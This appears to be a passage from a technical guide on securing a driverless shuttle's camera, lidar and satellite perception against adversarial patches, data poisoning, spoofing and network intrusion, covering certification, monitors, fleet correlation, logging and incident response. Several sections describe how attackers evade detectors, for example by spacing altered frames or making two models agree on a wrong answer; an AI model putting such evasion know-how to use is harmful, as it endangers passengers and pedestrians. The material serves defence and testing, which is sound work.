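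AdROD, the researchers' own defence, learns only from normal images. For every camera frame, it generates ten slightly different detectors from random numbers and combines their results, so an attacker can't know in advance which detectors a patch has to fool. On a small vehicle computer, this reduced the processing rate from about 67 frames a second to 5.4. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle would travel about a metre between frames. A lighter version starts the extra detectors only after a tracked object has been missing for three frames. It processed 13.9 frames a second under attack, but it can't recover a sign that the ordinary detector missed from the start.

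In the team's outdoor test with a printed patch, the full version cut the attack's average success rate to 2.5 per cent. On recordings from another organisation's vehicle, travelling at the shuttle's speed, it cut the rate from 72–76 per cent to only 22–31 per cent. The second result is the better guide for a manufacturer whose cameras differ from those in the laboratory.

### What a robustness certificate guarantees

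Experiments can't rule out that a better attack exists, so certified robustness replaces them with a mathematical proof for each input. For an image x, the proof guarantees that the classifier gives the same answer for every image x′ with ‖x − x′‖₂ ≤ ε, where ε is the certified radius. The L2 norm ‖x − x′‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values.

One way to get a certificate is to limit how fast the network's output can change. For example, a network might compute a score f(x) and report a pedestrian if the score is positive. If changing the image by d changes the score by at most K × d, an attacker must change the image by at least |f(x)|/K to reverse the answer. This minimum is the certified radius, which is 0.6 for a score of 0.6 and K = 1.

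Finding a small K is difficult. Engineers can multiply the limits of the individual layers to get K, but ten layers with a limit of 2 each give K = 1,024, which shrinks the radius to about 0.0006. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoid this growth in *LipNeXt* by building networks from layers that never enlarge a change. They scaled this design to more than a billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 per cent at a radius of 1, compared with earlier networks of this type. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and certifies at the given radius.

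The other main method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) defines it as adding random noise to the image many times and choosing the label the classifier gives most often. If that label has a probability p above 0.5, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The software has to estimate p from samples, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

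Sampling requires a lot of computation. The computer in Wu and colleagues' test would need about 15 seconds to process 1,000 noisy copies of a single frame. Some versions also remove the noise before classifying, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) uses a 552-million-parameter network for that step on ImageNet. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation and reports certification almost ten times as fast. It also reports that one earlier method's certified accuracy on small pictures fell from 69.8 to 29.2 per cent as the permitted change, measured by the sum of all pixel changes, rose from 0.5 to 3.

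These radii are far smaller than the change a sticker makes to an image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning a single pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, an L2 distance of √3, or about 1.7. A certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover even that change, and a sticker on a nearby stop sign may cover hundreds of pixels. Some methods certify against patches instead. One of them, ObjectSeeker, took 97 times as long as the ordinary detector in Wu and colleagues' comparison, and stop-sign patches of three designs still succeeded in 60 to 76 per cent of cases. For the shuttle, certification is currently more useful for comparing candidate networks than for protection on the road.

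### When one attack defeats several sensors

A second sensor helps only if the attacker can't defeat both with the same action. Using different types of sensor doesn't guarantee this. Gupta and Passerone describe a patch that hides a person from both visible-light and infrared detectors, because its shape affects both. They also cite attacks that use 3D-printed objects to target cameras and lidar together.

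The team should therefore check whether each pair of sensors shares a weakness, such as an object that could fool both or a dependence on the same computer, power supply or clock. If the same network interprets the camera and lidar data, a poisoned training set can affect how it interprets both, even when the sensors work correctly. High-dynamic-range imaging may help a camera cope with a blinding light, but it doesn't help with stickers.

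The rule for combining the sensors' readings matters as much as the number of sensors. Braking for anything that either sensor detects protects pedestrians but causes more false alarms. This trade-off is usually worthwhile at 20 kilometres per hour, provided that the shuttle brakes gently enough for standing passengers.

### Network protection and suppliers' remote access

Inside the shuttle, authentication codes protect messages from forgery. As Breier and Hou note, these schemes assume that every computer's keys stay secret and that nobody can bypass its start-up and update checks. An intruder who controls the perception computer can send false object lists with valid codes. Segmentation limits the damage by dividing the network into zones, with a gateway that passes only approved messages between them.

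For remote access, Medam and Quinelato treat who may connect and what they may do as separate questions. In their factory, an identity check admits a supplier, and a filter in front of each old controller lets the supplier read values but blocks commands that change them. The shuttle's battery supplier could likewise be allowed to read temperatures but not to cut the power.

Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and neighbouring Akershus, investigated such access in 2025. It tested a new Chinese bus from Yutong and a three-year-old Dutch bus from VDL in an isolated space inside a mountain (*We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*). Worries about surveillance partly prompted the study, according to Fortune (2025), but the buses' cameras were not connected to the internet.

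The update system was the greater concern. Yutong could access each bus, including the control system for its battery and power supply, through a mobile connection for software updates and diagnostics. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop a bus or make it unusable. The VDL bus couldn't receive remote updates, so it lacked this weakness, but its security fixes have to wait for a workshop visit.

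The bus was easy to isolate because its systems were not closely integrated and had only one outside connection. Bus-News reports that removing the SIM card cuts it off completely. Ruter is also introducing a delay to examine updates before they reach a bus, developing its own firewalls, and tightening its purchasing requirements. The access affects more than one city because Yutong has about 110,000 buses in 130 countries and regions, according to RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore.

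These measures would be less effective for the shuttle. A bus driver can keep driving without a mobile connection, but a driverless shuttle may depend on it for remote supervision, so cutting the connection has to trigger a safe stop. Delaying an update helps if an engineer can understand its contents, but nobody can find a backdoor by reading network weights. The operator could instead run each new network on one shuttle without passengers for a week before releasing it to the fleet. Ruter warns that the risk will grow as buses become more automated, and wants requirements in place before then.

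### Limits and fallbacks in the vehicle

A plausibility limit rejects values that can't be true or safe. At 20 kilometres per hour, the shuttle moves about 0.6 metres in a tenth of a second, so the software can reject a satellite position that jumps by 3 metres in that time. An attacker who shifts the position by 10 centimetres a second would stay below this limit and move the shuttle a metre sideways in ten seconds. To detect such a gradual shift, the software has to compare the satellite position with an independent estimate from the wheels and the lidar.

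The fallback must not depend on the component under attack. If the satellite position is false, the shuttle can't use it to drive to a safe stopping place. It could instead hold its lane with lidar and stop once it is clear of any crossing. If the perception network fails to detect a pedestrian, a fallback that uses the same network will miss her too.

A separate lidar brake would avoid this second problem. A small computer reads the lidar directly and stops the shuttle for any solid object in its path, without trying to identify it. If the computer reacts in 0.3 seconds and the shuttle brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 8 metres to stop, so the brake can ignore everything more than about 10 metres away. This reduces false alarms. The brake is still vulnerable to lidar spoofing, although the long-range spoofer that Sato and colleagues tested was less effective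 at hiding pedestrians at close range.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence can look strong because the test attack was designed without that defence in mind. Wu and colleagues tested a defence that finds and masks suspicious patches but works mainly on square ones. It reduced the success rate of a square patch on a person from 59 to 12 per cent, but that of a rectangular patch only from 69 to 64 per cent. Another defence, which smooths out sharp contrasts in the image, slightly increased the success rate of a patch with smooth textures, from 38 to 41 per cent.

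An attacker who knew about these defences could evade them just by using a different shape or texture. Details of the defences are hard to keep secret because employees change jobs and anyone can buy a scrapped vehicle. Testers should therefore assume that the attacker knows everything except keys and random numbers drawn during operation.

Wu and colleagues tested AdROD in this way. An attacker's knowledge of how it generates detectors raised the success rate of stop-sign patches from 19.5 to at most 25.7 per cent. This is encouraging, but some of the attacks were weak. A patch optimised against ten generated detectors was also meant to fool the undefended detector, but did so in only 22 to 33 per cent of cases, so a more patient attacker might find a better patch.

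### Robust models or barriers around them?

The argument for robust models is that the vehicle sometimes has no other source of information. Lidar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, and a map doesn't contain a stop sign that workers put up this morning. Improving the model can also change what the vehicle does. In Wu and colleagues' driving simulation, an undefended car missed more altered stop signs as its speed increased, while neither version of AdROD missed any at speeds up to 35 kilometres per hour.

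One argument for system-level barriers is that model defences cover only part of the problem. Adversarial training protects mainly against attacks like those in the training set, and certificates cover only very small changes. Neither helps when an intruder changes the object list after the network has produced it. Evidence from real cars also supports such barriers. Wang and colleagues found that in some commercial cars the system around the model includes a sign memory, which is one likely reason why most published attacks failed.

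Barriers can also fail, as Sato and colleagues' lidar spoofing showed, but an independent barrier gives the attacker one more thing to defeat. Engineers can also usually test a simple barrier more thoroughly than a neural network. The shuttle's team should therefore spend first on barriers where a second source of information exists, and on robust training where the camera is the only source.

### Three threats and a fixed budget

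Suppose the team has €400,000 to address three threats: stickers on a stop sign, false labels for people with umbrellas, and an intruder who enters through the operator's remote service. The costs and ratings here are illustrative.

| Measure | Cost | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Stop lines in a signed map; the planner follows the stricter source | €40,000 | Makes the stickers ineffective at mapped junctions |
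| Adversarial training on altered signs | €150,000 | Makes the stickers less likely to work |
| Edit log, second reviewer and separately controlled test images | €90,000 | Makes false labels harder to add and easier to trace |
| Separate lidar brake | €130,000 | Stops for many pedestrians whom the network misses or an intruder deletes |
| Gateway that passes a short list of commands | €80,000 | Blocks the route from the modem to the driving computers |
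| Authenticated object lists | €70,000 | Blocks forged lists on the onboard network |
| Six-week test by outsiders who know all the measures | €60,000 | Provides evidence that the measures work |

All seven measures together would cost €620,000. The team leaves out adversarial training because the map counters the same threat for about a quarter of the price. It also postpones the authenticated lists because they would stop only an intruder already on the onboard network, while the lidar brake also protects people whom a poisoned neural network fails to detect. The other five measures cost exactly €400,000.

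The team doesn't lower any risk value until the outside test is complete, following Breier and Hou's rule that a design should not be rated as resistant without evidence. If the testers fail to cross the gateway in six weeks, the remote attack scores 17 points for time, 6 for expertise and 3 for restricted knowledge, a total of 26, which makes feasibility very low. For the false labels, an attacker would now need expert skill (6 points), confidential knowledge of the checks (7), moderate access (4) and up to a month (4), so the total rises from 11 to 21 and feasibility falls from high to low.

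| Threat | Risk before | Residual risk | What could still happen | Assumption to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stop sign | 3 to 5 | 2 at mapped junctions; 3 to 5 at temporary signs | Someone alters a stop sign that isn't on the map | The operator reports roadworks before the first trip of the day |
| False labels | 5 | 3 | Two reviewers cooperate, or an intruder controls both accounts | The reviewers work for different companies and use separate logins |
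| Remote entry | 5 | 2 | An intruder finds a flaw in the gateway and forges an object list | Nobody adds a command to the gateway's list without a new risk analysis |

The lidar brake also creates a risk, since a false lidar signal can now stop the shuttle directly. The team adds this risk to the threat list and rates it by the same method as the others.

A named manager signs the statement, which includes the date, the version of the network and the measures the team postponed. Each assumption also needs an owner and an agreed response in case the assumption fails. If workers put up a stop sign without telling the operator, for example, the shuttles must avoid that street or carry an attendant until the sign is on the map.

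## Detecting attacks in operation

When the team accepted the residual risks, it relied on assumptions that can fail while the shuttles are in service. Someone may also find an attack that no test covered. Each shuttle therefore needs monitors, which are programs that check its data for signs of an attack while it drives.

A monitor takes an input, such as a camera image or a satellite position, and computes a score for how unusual it is. If the score passes a threshold, usually for some minimum time, the monitor raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms.

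### Manipulated images

One way to detect a manipulated image is to give it to two different models and compare their outputs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) uses an object detector, which draws a box around each object, and a segmentation model, which marks each object's pixels. Detections from the two models match if they have the same label and their boxes overlap enough. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of the share of the detector's objects that have a match and the share of the segmentation model's objects that have one. A low score triggers an alarm. If the detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight and six match, the shares are 0.6 and 0.75, and the score is 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

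The researchers made faint changes to 1,000 street images from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. Their monitor detected 99.9 per cent of the attacks on one of the best pairs of models and processed 20 images a second. Surprisingly, the best pairs consisted of similar models. An attack on one model also affected the other, but the two models detected different false objects, so their outputs disagreed strongly.

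An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to make both models give the same wrong answer. In one comparison, this raised the average score of attacked images from 0.1 or less to 0.52, while clean images averaged 0.91. The team would then have to set the threshold closer to the clean images' scores and accept more false alarms.

*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) detects camera attacks by comparing overlapping views from three cameras and two successive moments. Its neural network learned from examples of three attacks: blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. In the driving simulator CARLA, it classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 clean ones. By the 3/n rule, the false-alarm rate could still be about 0.17 per cent, which at 20 frames a second would mean a false alarm about every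 30 seconds.

The test also used the same three attacks as the training. A method trained only on clean images partly separated the blurred images from the clean ones, but not the other two kinds. The perfect result is therefore weak evidence that the network can detect attacks it has never encountered.

Some defences also try to remove the suspicious part of an image, which can do more harm than the attack. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the software detected only 4 per cent of genuine signs with one such defence. It detected 97 per cent with another, but that defence gave the weakest protection.

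### Agreement between sensors

If the camera measures an obstacle at 12 metres and the lidar measures it at 7, at least one of them is wrong. *RACF* (Tsai, Rastgoftar and Hariri, 2026) describes a monitor that compares this kind of disagreement with two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the vehicle uses the camera's distance. Above the upper one, it uses a corrected distance, which a model predicts from recent measurements. In between, it blends the two distances.

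The researchers tested this on a small robotic car with a patch that covered at least nine-tenths of a stop sign for up to three seconds. The car stopped in time in all 30 trials without an attack, in 5 of 30 with the attack and no defence, and in 24 of 30 when the defence was added. Most of the remaining failures occurred when the patch stayed for the full three seconds, because the prediction becomes less useful as the last good measurement gets older. Each cycle took about 49 milliseconds, during which the shuttle would travel 27 centimetres.

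This kind of monitor can't detect false data that both sensors agree on, and *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies attackers who deceive camera and lidar together. When the sensors disagree, the monitor can't always identify which one is wrong. A third source, such as radar or the shuttle's own motion, can help identify it.

### Consistency over time and with physics

A pedestrian can't move five metres between two frames a tenth of a second apart, since that would be 180 kilometres per hour. A person whom the shuttle has tracked to eight metres ahead shouldn't vanish from an open road either. Engineers can write rules that flag such implausible changes without training a model, and an investigator can easily understand why a rule triggered an alarm.

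The shuttle can check its own movement in the same way. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) compare the position calculated from lidar scans with the movement measured by inertial sensors, which register acceleration and rotation. They use a weighted sum of the errors in direction and speed as a score, and report that it detects lidar spoofing with over 90 per cent accuracy. False laser pulses don't affect inertial sensors, but small errors in these sensors accumulate, so they are a better check over seconds than over minutes.

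The timing of sensor data also needs checking, because an attacker who alters timestamps can make the shuttle combine a genuine camera image with a genuine lidar scan from a different moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends checking that message counters always increase, that delays stay within their usual range, and that the sensor data agree with the vehicle's measured motion.

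### The residual test

A residual is the difference between a measurement and a prediction of it. A large residual matters more when the sensor is normally precise, so the residual test scales it by its usual size:

g = rᵀS⁻¹r, where r = z − ẑ

Here z is the measurement, ẑ is the prediction and S is the covariance matrix, which describes how large the residuals normally are and how they vary together. If the residuals in different directions are independent, g is the sum of the squared residuals, each divided by its variance.

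Suppose the shuttle's wheel sensors and gyroscope predict that it will move 5.6 metres forward and not at all sideways in one second. The satellite receiver reports 5.7 metres forward and 0.7 sideways. If the residuals normally have a standard deviation of 0.2 metres in each direction, then:

g = (0.1/0.2)² + (0.7/0.2)² = 0.25 + 12.25 = 12.5

For two independent, normally distributed errors, g exceeds 9.2 in only 1 per cent of clean samples. The monitor therefore flags this one.

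The monitor can catch a slower shift that stays below the threshold by keeping a running total of how far g exceeds a set level, for example 3, each second. A sideways shift of 0.45 metres a second then adds about 2 to the total each second. The total passes 9.2 after five seconds, but by then the reported position is more than two metres off. A shift of 0.1 metres a second would add nothing, so the shuttle still needs the comparison with lidar.

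In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) give a neural network the residual, its rate of change and a running total. Their monitor raises an alarm only after several positive results in a row. On test recordings from the AV-GPS dataset, it flagged 84.8 per cent of attacked samples and 0.27 per cent of clean ones, with a detection delay of 3.5 seconds. Without the running total, it flagged only 12 per cent of attacked samples, and the delay rose to 166 seconds.

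The detector performed worse on a separate recording with two attacks. It found both, but took 35 seconds on average and wrongly flagged 12.7 per cent of clean samples. A simpler detector based on a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position, took 25.5 seconds and raised no false alarms. The shuttle's team should therefore try the simpler method first and test both on its own routes.

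*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) sets its detection threshold at the largest gap between the satellite position and the in-vehicle sensors in its driving data. This avoids most false alarms in similar conditions, but a single bad measurement can raise the threshold and let smaller attacks go undetected.

The residual test works only if the attacker can't influence the prediction. During the stealthy attack in ud din and Ahmed's lane-keeping simulation, false positions gradually shifted the filter's estimate, so the test flagged only 0.3 per cent of samples. It flagged 8 per cent of replayed values, while the five trained detectors flagged 65 to 79 per cent.

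### Intrusion detection on the vehicle network

An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and raises an alarm when the traffic looks abnormal. Most cars still use the Controller Area Network (CAN), which has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. Every message has an identifier, which shows its type, and up to eight bytes of data.

*Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) combines two detectors. The first, trained on labelled examples of attacks, classifies each message by its identifier and data. The second, trained only on normal traffic, compresses a block of 100 identifiers and then reconstructs them, which works poorly if their order is unusual. Either detector can raise the alarm.

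On the Car Hacking dataset, recorded from a real vehicle, the first detector missed 4 of 117,609 attack messages and wrongly flagged 7 of 502,591 clean ones. It took 0.25 milliseconds per message. The second detector has to wait for a block of messages to fill, which takes 50 milliseconds at 2,000 messages a second. For one car, the researchers set its threshold so that it raised no false alarms on 150 normal blocks. At 2,000 messages a second, those blocks cover less than eight seconds of traffic, so a manufacturer would need a much longer recording.

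The second detector does not check the data bytes. If an intruder deletes a pedestrian from the object list but keeps the message's usual identifier and timing, only the first detector could flag the message, and only if the change resembled an attack in its training data. Authentication codes would protect more reliably against this forgery.

Attackers can also adapt to such detectors. *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS* (Hossain and Moriano, 2026) tested five detectors on the ROAD dataset, which contains over 3.5 hours of traffic from a real car. When data bytes, which range from 0 to 255, were changed by at most 5, all five detectors missed many more attacks, although attempts to provoke false alarms mostly failed. The study did not check whether the altered messages would still have had their harmful effect, so it may overstate the danger.

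### Reading the published results

| Monitor | Test data | Attacks detected | False alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two image models (Chen and colleagues) | BDD100K street images | 99.9% of images | Depends on the threshold | About 50 ms |
| Three cameras (Sahu and colleagues) | CARLA simulator | 100% of samples | 0 of 1,780 | 0.16 ms |
| Position residual (Sabir and colleagues) | AV-GPS test recordings | 84.8% of samples | 0.27% of samples | 3.5 s |
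| Network messages (Khandelwal and Shreejith) | Car Hacking | All but 4 of 117,609 messages | 7 of 502,591 | 0.25 ms |

The delays in the table are not directly comparable. The position monitor's 3.5 seconds run from the start of the attack to a confirmed alarm, while the other figures cover only the time to process one input.

The false-alarm rates also have different denominators. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, a 2026 study of when drivers take over from automated systems, reports that one alarm setting had a false-alarm rate of 5.3 per cent per short interval but 10.0 per cent per longer window, and that neither was a rate per hour of driving. An operator needs the hourly rate. At 2,000 messages a second, 7 errors in 502,591 clean messages would mean a false alarm every 36 seconds, or about 100 an hour.

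### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an attacker targets one trip in a million, and a detector catches 99 per cent of attacks but also raises an alarm on 0.1 per cent of clean trips. In a million trips, it produces about one true alarm and 1,000 false ones. More generally, if p is the share of trips under attack, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, the chance that an alarm is true is:

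pD / (pD + (1 − p)F)

Here the figure is about 0.1 per cent, and raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change it. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) therefore argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that false alarms are still a main cause of alert fatigue, in which analysts can no longer keep up with their alarms.

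For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million trips. By the 3/n rule, showing this would require about three million clean trips without a false alarm. Ten shuttles that each make 30 trips a day would need about 27 years to complete that many trips.

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, the same fleet would have a false alarm about every three days. An analyst could easily review that many, but passengers would not accept an emergency stop each time. The acceptable rate therefore depends on what the alarm triggers.

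False alarms are a much worse problem for a monitor that judges individual samples. At one sample every millisecond and an error rate of 1 per cent, it raises about ten a second, or 36,000 an hour, before any grouping.

### Grouping, second checks and delay

With grouping, the monitor waits for several suspicious samples before it raises an alarm. If errors were independent, requiring five suspicious samples in a row would reduce false alarms from ten a second to about one every four months. The chance of five successive errors is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion, and the monitor checks about 86 million samples a day.

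Real errors are not independent, because a pothole or a patch of glare can affect hundreds of samples in succession. Five milliseconds is therefore too short to rule out such a cause. The monitor might instead raise an alarm only when 80 per cent of the samples in half a second are suspicious. The team should measure the false-alarm rate of the complete rule on ordinary trips, because multiplying the error rates of single samples gives a figure that is far too low.

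An attacker can also evade a rule that requires consecutive alarms by spacing out the altered frames. In simulations by Sahu and colleagues, blurring only every eleventh frame reduced one driving system's score from 100 to 36. A rule requiring two suspicious frames in a row would never have triggered, but one that counts suspicious frames over two seconds could catch this attack.

A second check should use different information from the first monitor. Suppose a lidar check confirms 95 per cent of real attacks and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the first monitor's false alarms. The 1,000 false alarms in a million trips fall to 10, while the detection rate falls from 99 to 94 per cent. But if heavy rain causes a third of the false alarms and also makes the lidar check wrongly confirm them, about 340 false alarms remain.

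Each check takes time, during which the vehicle keeps moving.

| Check | Delay | Distance at 20 km/h | Distance at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five samples in a row | 0.005 s | 3 cm | 8 cm |
| Three lidar scans | 0.3 s | 1.7 m | 5 m |
| Half-second window | 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 8.3 m |
| Position monitor with running total | 3.5 s | 19 m | 58 m |
| Remote operator looks at the video | 10 s | 56 m | 167 m |

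With a half-second window, the shuttle can still stop for a pedestrian 15 metres ahead, but not if it waits for a remote operator. The monitor can therefore issue a provisional warning at once, which makes the shuttle slow gently, and issue a confirmed alarm later.

### Weather, wear and model drift

Many harmless changes produce the same symptoms as an attack. Fog and glare cause mismatches between camera and lidar data, and tall buildings reflect satellite signals, which shifts the reported position. If tyre wear reduces a wheel's radius by 2 per cent, the wheel sensors overestimate the shuttle's speed by about 0.1 metres a second at 20 kilometres per hour. That error is as large as the one caused by the slow satellite attack that the residual test missed.

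Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions diverge from a model's training data. New building fronts, winter clothing or a replacement camera can cause it in both the perception network and the monitor. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* warns that detectors trained on a limited set of timing patterns may fail in unfamiliar driving conditions.

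If the monitor keeps updating its model of normal data, an attacker who changes the data slowly enough could train it to accept the attack as normal. Engineers should therefore approve each new threshold and keep a fixed set of old recordings, including some of attacks, to check that the monitor still detects those attacks.

Loosening the threshold in the rain creates a similar problem, because an attacker can wait for rain. It is safer to keep the threshold and reduce the shuttle's speed, which gives the monitor more time. The log should record the weather with each alarm, and an analyst shouldn't dismiss an alarm just because it was raining.

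### Monitoring the whole fleet

A vehicle security operations centre collects reports from many vehicles and looks for patterns that no single vehicle could detect. *From ECU to VSOC* (2025) describes how such a centre can work with onboard detectors to find misuse of the diagnostic commands that workshops use. The vehicle reports security events in a standard format, the centre adds information about known threats, and analysts follow written playbooks to check each alert. The researchers have not yet tested these methods on real vehicles.

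The centre also needs records from outside the vehicles. *Cybersecurity Throughout Vehicle Lifecycle*, a web page by Upstream, which sells such monitoring, recommends combining logs from vehicles, communication channels and back-end systems. For the shuttle, a login to the remote service from a new location and a diagnostic session at the depot may each be harmless. If the session starts two minutes after the login and no workshop visit is scheduled, someone should investigate.

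The same error by several vehicles at one place is especially informative because it is unlikely to happen by chance. Suppose each trip has a 1 per cent chance of one unexplained hard stop, equally likely on any of 100 stretches of the route. In 300 trips a day, the operator would expect three such stops, or an average of 0.03 per stretch. Four on the same stretch in one day would happen by chance about once in 800 years.

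The operator can use the cluster to decide where to look, but it doesn't prove that anyone attacked the shuttles. A new mirror or low sun could also cause it, and other patterns suggest other causes.

| Where the errors cluster | Likely causes | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One place, many shuttles | Altered sign, pattern on a wall, false signal, new reflection | Visit the place and compare it with older recordings |
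| One shuttle, many places | Worn sensor, bad calibration, intrusion into that shuttle | Exchange the sensor and compare the software with the approved version |
| One software version, many places | Poisoned data, faulty training, wrong threshold | Run the previous version on the same recordings |
| All shuttles in one area at the same time | Bad weather, jamming, map error | Compare weather reports and data from other vehicles |

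Correlation takes time, so it mostly protects later vehicles. It will also miss a one-off attack on a single shuttle. The centre should receive the monitors' scores as well as their alarms, because ten slightly raised scores at the same bend may reveal an attack that never triggered an alarm.

### What to log, and what it costs in privacy

Tsai and colleagues logged the detection status, confidence, estimated distance, brake command and time for every frame in their trials. An investigator could use these logs to find out whether a car failed to detect a sign or detected it and braked too late, but the operator needs somewhat more data to investigate an attack.

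| Minimum record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Time from a synchronised clock, with the clock's status | In what order did things happen? |
| Versions and hashes of the network, map, gateway rules and monitor thresholds | What exactly was running? |
| Position from each source separately | Which source was wrong? |
| Object list with confidence scores, planned path, steering and brake commands | Where in the chain did the error begin? |
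| Monitor scores, alarms and sensor faults | Did the monitors react, and when? |
| Logins, diagnostic sessions, updates, remote commands and rejected messages | Did someone enter the system? |
| Raw camera and lidar data from 30 seconds before to 10 seconds after a trigger | What was really in front of the shuttle? |

Collisions, hard braking, lane departures and passengers' complaints should trigger the saving of raw data, as alarms do, because a successful stealthy attack raises no alarm. A complaint may arrive a day later, so the shuttle should keep its most recent 72 hours of raw data, continuously overwriting the oldest.

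An intruder may try to delete evidence from the shuttle's log. To make this detectable, the shuttle can include in each log entry a hash of the previous one and send the latest hash to a separate server every minute. If someone later changes the earlier entries, the log will no longer match the hashes on the server. An intruder can still write false entries after the break-in, so the server should keep its own record of commands and logins.

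Raw recordings show faces, number plates and who gets on or off at which stop. Over several weeks, they could reveal where a passenger lives and when she visits a clinic. Blurring faces before storage would protect people but change the pixels, so investigators could no longer rerun the network on exactly what the camera recorded. The operator can instead encrypt the originals, require two people to open them, and delete them after the 72 hours unless a trigger has marked them for an investigation.

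The technical logs contain much less personal information, and the operator should keep them for longer. It should keep version and login records as long as the supplier keeps its training logs, but it could delete the object list for an uneventful trip after a few months.

Vehicles can also use federated learning to improve a shared detector without uploading their network traffic. Each vehicle trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) uses this method for a network detector that takes 0.6 milliseconds per decision. But an intruder who controls one vehicle could send harmful changes, and the operator would still need the original messages to investigate an incident. The entry for fleet recordings on the team's asset list should also cover the copies stored in each shuttle, since anyone who steals them could learn the passengers' movements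 and use the recordings to design an attack on the cameras.

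## Responding to an incident and recovering

An alarm, a passenger's complaint or a call from the police can start an incident response. The shuttle has to react within seconds, before anyone knows the cause. The operator then has hours to contain the problem and save the evidence, and the manufacturer usually needs weeks to find the cause and fix it. The team should decide as much as it can in advance about how to handle each of these stages.

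### Seconds: the shuttle reacts alone

Since most alarms are false, the shuttle should begin with the mildest response that reduces the danger. Slowing from 20 to 10 kilometres per hour cuts its braking distance from about 6 metres to 1.5, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. Slowing down also gives the monitors more time to confirm the alarm.

| What the monitors report | Response |
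|---|---|
| One suspicious score | Slow gently to 10 km/h |
| The satellite position disagrees with wheels and lidar | Ignore the satellites and continue to the next stop on the other sensors |
| Camera and lidar disagree about an obstacle | Slow down, and brake for anything that either sensor reports |
| The object list fails its authentication check | Enter a minimal-risk condition, relying on the separate lidar brake |

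Some designs switch to a second driving system. Mobileye, a supplier of driving systems, told The Drive for *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* that two of its driving agents plan separate routes and a third component, the Guardian, evaluates safety and feasibility. Mobileye therefore sees no problem in misleading signs, but this is the vendor's own judgement and depends on the same sign not misleading both agents.

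A minimal-risk condition needs planning because the safest place to stop is rarely where the shuttle is when the alarm sounds. The team should mark on the map all stretches, such as junctions, level crossings and fire station exits, where the shuttle must not stop unless something is in its way. If an alarm sounds on one of these stretches, the shuttle moves forward slowly until it is past the stretch.

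### Why stopping a whole fleet is dangerous

Suppose junctions and crossings make up 8 per cent of the route. If ten shuttles stop at random points at the same moment, the chance that at least one blocks a junction or crossing is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. With 100 shuttles, it is practically certain.

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. The incident was not malicious, but it disrupted Waymo's cars, which treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes request remote confirmation first. The cars got through 7,000 dark signals, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025), but the requests arrived faster than the company could answer them. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them.

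SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported in its account of a public hearing the following March that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled and that people had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and robotaxis blocked firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. In one case, city staff waited almost an hour for Waymo to respond. Fortune put the company's fleet in the city at only "hundreds", so the 1,500 figure may count some cars more than once.

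The shuttle's operator could face the same queue on a smaller scale. If all ten shuttles ask for help at once and one remote worker needs two minutes for each, the last one stands in the road for 20 minutes. An attacker might cause such a queue without breaking into any computer, for example by jamming satellite signals across the town so that many shuttles ask for help at once. The operator should test its control room with every shuttle asking for help at the same time, keep a separate telephone line for the emergency services, and have its own crew to move vehicles.

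The largest later case was in Wuhan on the evening of 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped. Reuters (2026) reported that the police blamed a "system failure" and that the cause was still under investigation. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the cars did not pull over, and some stood in the middle lane of ring roads. Nobody reported injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) notes that videos showed other vehicles hitting some of the stopped cars from behind.

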